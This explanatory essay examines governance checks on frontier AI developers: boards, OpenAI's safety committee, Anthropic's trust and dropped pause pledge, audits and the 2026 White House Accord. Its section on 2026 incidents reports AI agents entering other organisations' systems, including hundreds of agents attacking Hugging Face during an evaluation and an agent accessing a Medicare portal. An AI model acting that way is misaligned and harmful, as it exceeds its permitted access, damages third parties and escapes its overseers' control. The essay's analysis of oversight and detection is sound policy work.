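Companies don't need permission from an American regulator to train a new AI model, so the developers of the most capable models (frontier developers) rely mostly on checks they set up themselves. A board of directors sits above the staff who review an agent's work. Some developers also have a nonprofit or trust that appoints the board, and a growing number use outside auditors or evaluators. Whether any of these can stop a dangerous project depends largely on who appoints them, who informs them and what they can enforce.

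### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. Few boards in the industry had more formal power than the nonprofit's, whose directors controlled the business, chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

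The directors had also struggled to find out what the company was doing. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But a law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for the new board concluded that his conduct had not required it. The firm also found that the directors had removed him without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

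It is therefore hard to know whether a better-prepared board could have upheld the same decision. But the affair shows that a legal power to dismiss someone may have little effect if almost all the staff are willing to leave with him. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the board had less causal power than its legal documents suggested.

### A safety committee with a right to say no

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company also created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, Altman left the committee and the board gave it wider powers.

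OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its for-profit business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, and they used that power to obtain conditions.

The California Attorney General (2025) required the safety committee to belong to the OpenAI Foundation and to have an "effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security. A contract between the two organisations must guarantee this right, and the Attorney General gets a copy. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the Delaware attorney general's statement, reported that the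 committee can stop a product's release. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* adds that the for-profit's directors must consider only the company's mission on safety questions, not shareholders' financial interests.

These terms are much stronger than the first committee's, but the choice of directors weakens them. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. However, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were virtually identical, with Kolter the one exception. A director who approves a risky plan on one board would have to criticise it on the other.

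Delaware asked for a little more separation between the Foundation's board and the for-profit's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, must be off the for-profit's board within a year. The second director, besides the chair, appears to be Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the safety committee, and he attends the for-profit's board as a non-voting observer. Two other appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. If nobody else has joined or left since OpenAI published its list of eight directors, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board, which they are supposed to supervise.

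Accounts also differ on who can remove the for-profit's directors. Obsolete says only the Foundation can appoint or remove them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, describes only the power to appoint as exclusive. The difference would matter if a director blocked a profitable release and investors wanted that director removed.

Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to do so in 2023, but the result tends to support his view.

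In a later update, Not For Private Gain (2026) stated that the new arrangement faced its "most significant test yet" nine months after the restructuring, which would be July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation, before the model's release. A right to block releases cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. But California's wording covers development as well as deployment, so the committee could have intervened earlier if someone had told it about the danger.

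In late September, safety concerns led OpenAI to cancel the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Outsiders can't tell from the cancellation alone whether the committee insisted on it or managers had already decided. The committee could settle that by publishing how often it has said no and what happened next.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023. It started with five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic, and trustees elect their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, the number of directors they elect rises in stages to a majority of the board.

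Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust is not made up mainly of people who also sit on the company's board. But its power takes longer to use. A trustee who objects to a launch planned for next week can't veto it. She has to persuade the other trustees to replace directors, and the new directors must then instruct the managers. Anthropic has to give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, but the trustees depend on staff and directors to tell them about most of what happens inside the company.

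Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic described this as a failsafe because the arrangement was experimental. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. If a few large investors could form that majority, the trustees could use their power only while those investors allowed it.

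Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees. Few people have the expertise for these positions, and many of them have worked for or with the companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave boards without anyone who could recognise a technical problem.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A company can also promise what it will do if a danger appears. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training or delay the release of more capable models whenever its safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

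Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer may achieve little if less careful ones continue and set the pace.

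That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. A promise to pause restrains a company mainly when pausing would set it back competitively, which happens when it has a close competitor. With the new exception, the policy restrains Anthropic least when it is most tempted to cut corners.

Nobody outside the company could enforce the original text. Under an earlier version of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the people responsible for keeping the commitments could also rewrite them. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. These may give outsiders better information, but no outside body can impose consequences if that information is alarming.

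The three bodies differ on each of the questions above.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who informs it | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Its own members | Mainly the chief executive | Dismissal of the chief executive, which staff and investors reversed |
| OpenAI's safety committee since 2025 | The Foundation's board | The company's managers, and members who attend the for-profit's board | Approval of safety decisions, including a halt to a release |
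| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Anthropic, with advance notice of some major actions | The election and removal of directors |

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Because these cases are dated, readers can compare when each incident happened with when anyone responsible found out.

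From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and moved to contain them.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside reports from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No person could have followed that much activity as it happened. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders examine the records within six weeks, since the Australian Ombudsman investigating Robodebt never got everything he needed. But METR and Redwood Research explained the attack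 afterwards and were not in a position to prevent it.

The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

Those two delays call for different remedies. Until August, nobody had linked the portal access to OpenAI, so no manager could have told the board about it. Better monitoring might have shortened that period. From August onwards, someone at OpenAI had the information and the government did not, so a rule setting a deadline for telling affected organisations would have helped more. A board committee that meets quarterly could easily have met once during the 84 days without hearing about the access.

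Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the first took place at least three months before the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine later put the number of cases Anthropic had reported at four.

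Meta and Google also had incidents, both involving the same contractor, a security company called Irregular. This doesn't show that Irregular caused either one, but two developers with separate boards and safety teams depended partly on the same outsider, so a mistake by Irregular could get past both. Using a contractor also adds another organisation to the problem of many hands. Unless the contract specifies who must report an escape, the developer and the contractor may each expect the other to do it.

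Oversight by government evaluators can fail too. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that examines advanced models, the last check on an agent was a volunteer software maintainer who had never been given the job of overseeing an AI system. An institution that relies on such a person, even by accident, transfers its risk to them without their agreement.

Ranking companies by how many incidents they have disclosed would be a mistake, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and a ranking would discourage thorough searches. *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, in Nautilus, cites an Axios report that companies and researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents. Nobody can turn these into a rate without knowing how many agent sessions there were and how carefully people looked for incidents.

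On 29 September, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. If the case reaches discovery, the nonprofit may be able to demand internal documents, which an auditor working under contract may have no power to do.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An annual audit is poorly suited to models that change every few months. If a control stops working at a random point in the year, it stays broken for six months on average before the next audit begins. An evaluator who works inside the company could notice within days.

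Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators on 12 September in an essay about slowing the development of new models until safeguards caught up. He thought the most effective method would be to regulate every frontier developer in the United States and require outside audits and permanent, embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The essay is more consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge than it might seem, because a law would slow its competitors too.

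An embedded evaluator doesn't have to rely on a report that managers have prepared. She could read an agent's logs, sit in on the meeting where staff decide whether to start a test, and ask why someone had switched off an alert. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in July with access to the right records might have connected the agents to Hugging Face sooner.

People who work inside a company for years tend to adopt their colleagues' view of what is normal. Before the financial crisis of 2008, federal examiners worked full-time inside the largest American banks. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that they were too deferential to those banks and hesitated to raise concerns. Those examiners had legal powers, whereas an evaluator at an AI company has only the powers her agreement gives her.

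Much therefore depends on that agreement. If the company can end her access whenever it likes, she has a reason to hold back some objections. A fixed term would help, as would the right to report to the board committee without a manager's approval and to tell a government body about a serious danger. Rotating her between companies might keep her from growing too close to one of them, although each developer would worry about her revealing its secrets to competitors.

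### Audits under state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits of frontier developers from 2028. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as part of a wave of state laws on transparency plans and the reporting of serious incidents. California has also passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

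A legal duty matters because a company can't drop it when a competitor catches up, but an authority still has to check compliance. New York City's law on hiring tools also required annual audits, and investigators found very few. There are far fewer frontier developers than employers, which should make them easier to monitor. An Illinois official could quickly find out whether each developer had an auditor, but not whether the auditor was competent.

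The start date is a more serious limitation. Most of the models that will be in use in 2028 don't exist yet, and by then developers will have trained several generations without the audits.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

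The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four layers that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
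2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

This arrangement resembles the one proposed earlier for the benefit office and has some of the same strengths. If Uber's testing unit had worked this way in 2018, Robbie Miller might have had a better way to raise his warning about poorly trained operators than emailing an executive.

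### The case for it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant step that the head of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right that this is new for some of the companies. According to Business Standard, frontier developers have mostly tested their own models and published their own assessments. An outside evaluator with even modest access could find problems that a company's staff no longer notice.

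The accord can also take effect much sooner than the legal duties in Illinois and the EU, because a company can appoint a board committee at its next meeting.

The agreement's vagueness can be an advantage for now. Nobody has shown which tests best predict whether an agent will enter somebody else's computer system, so a detailed law might commit every developer to the wrong tests. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. If the first year of audits reveals what works, legislators can use the findings to write a better law.

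### A promise without a penalty

The most common objection to the accord is that companies can ignore it without consequences. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Anthropic's pause pledge was also voluntary and lasted less than three years.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official from CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, compares the accord with the conditions CFIUS sets when it allows a risky deal. The law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. The former official's team would have struck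 out both words, because no one can show that a company has broken a belief.

The accord's closing lines add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is hard to read as mere opinion. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a developer that advertised an audit it never had. But it would be hard to prove that a company's controls fell short of the accord because, as the policy expert Luiza Jarovsky wrote in her commentary, the accord doesn't define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them.

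The four layers also include no report to the public or the government. A committee of the company's own board judges its conduct. Boards can be demanding, but at Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace any director who became too demanding. Independence would need a stricter definition there than at a company with thousands of small shareholders.

Several important companies are also missing from the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The text purports to cover firms that deploy frontier models too. Crowell & Moring observe that there are many more of those than firms that train them, and a benefit office that runs an agent on one of these models has made no commitment under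 the accord.

### Choosing one's own auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's main gap is its failure to establish who may do the audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its commitment with either a thorough examination or a favourable report on a few easy questions. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism doesn't depend on that interest.

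An auditor might assess controls that her own firm helped design. Or she might agree to leave the riskiest part of the system out of the audit, and customers would then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Both problems are familiar from financial auditing, where decades of rules have reduced but not eliminated them.

Some invented numbers show why the choice of auditor matters. Suppose a developer's controls have a serious flaw, and any one auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If an outsider picks the auditor, the developer has a 20% chance of a clean report. Now suppose the developer can sound out *k* auditors before signing a contract and hire one that would miss the flaw. If their judgements are independent, the chance that it finds one is

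1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*

With five auditors, this comes to about 67%. This can happen even if every auditor is honest and careful. The calculation assumes that the developer can predict each auditor's verdict, which overstates what it can know, but it would learn a good deal from a few meetings about scope and method.

Requiring the company to disclose every auditor it had approached would make this harder, as would assigning auditors at random from a list of qualified firms. Business Standard notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Desai would add minimum qualifications, published methods and an independent review of the auditors' own work. She also wants technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, to work with professional auditors, who know how to examine an organisation's controls. Either group alone could miss what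 the other would find, or turn the job into the kind of ritual Power described.

The cost of all this would be negligible for a large developer, but Desai warns that an expensive process could shut out small companies. Requirements that increase with a model's capabilities would solve most of this problem.

The signatories could agree on a common standard at their regular meetings, but they would then be setting the standard they have to meet. Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, may also make them hesitate. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that joint standards could raise antitrust questions, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A standard from a public body would avoid both problems.

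### The first deadlines

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. The White House then announced dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
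| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The accord's dates partly address the criticism that nobody can verify it. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Appointing an auditor within three months of signing is also fast compared with legislation.

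The deadlines come in an awkward order. An auditor needs criteria to judge controls against, but the companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The board committee should meet by the day the standards are due. At that point it can confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of rules, but it will have little evidence that any of them works. The companies also only "aim" to hold this meeting.

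The committee could ask for that evidence at its first meeting. It might have the auditor stage a breach in a sealed test environment, without warning the monitoring staff, and record when someone notices, when the chief executive hears about it and when the directors do. In the Medicare portal case, no one at OpenAI noticed until August.
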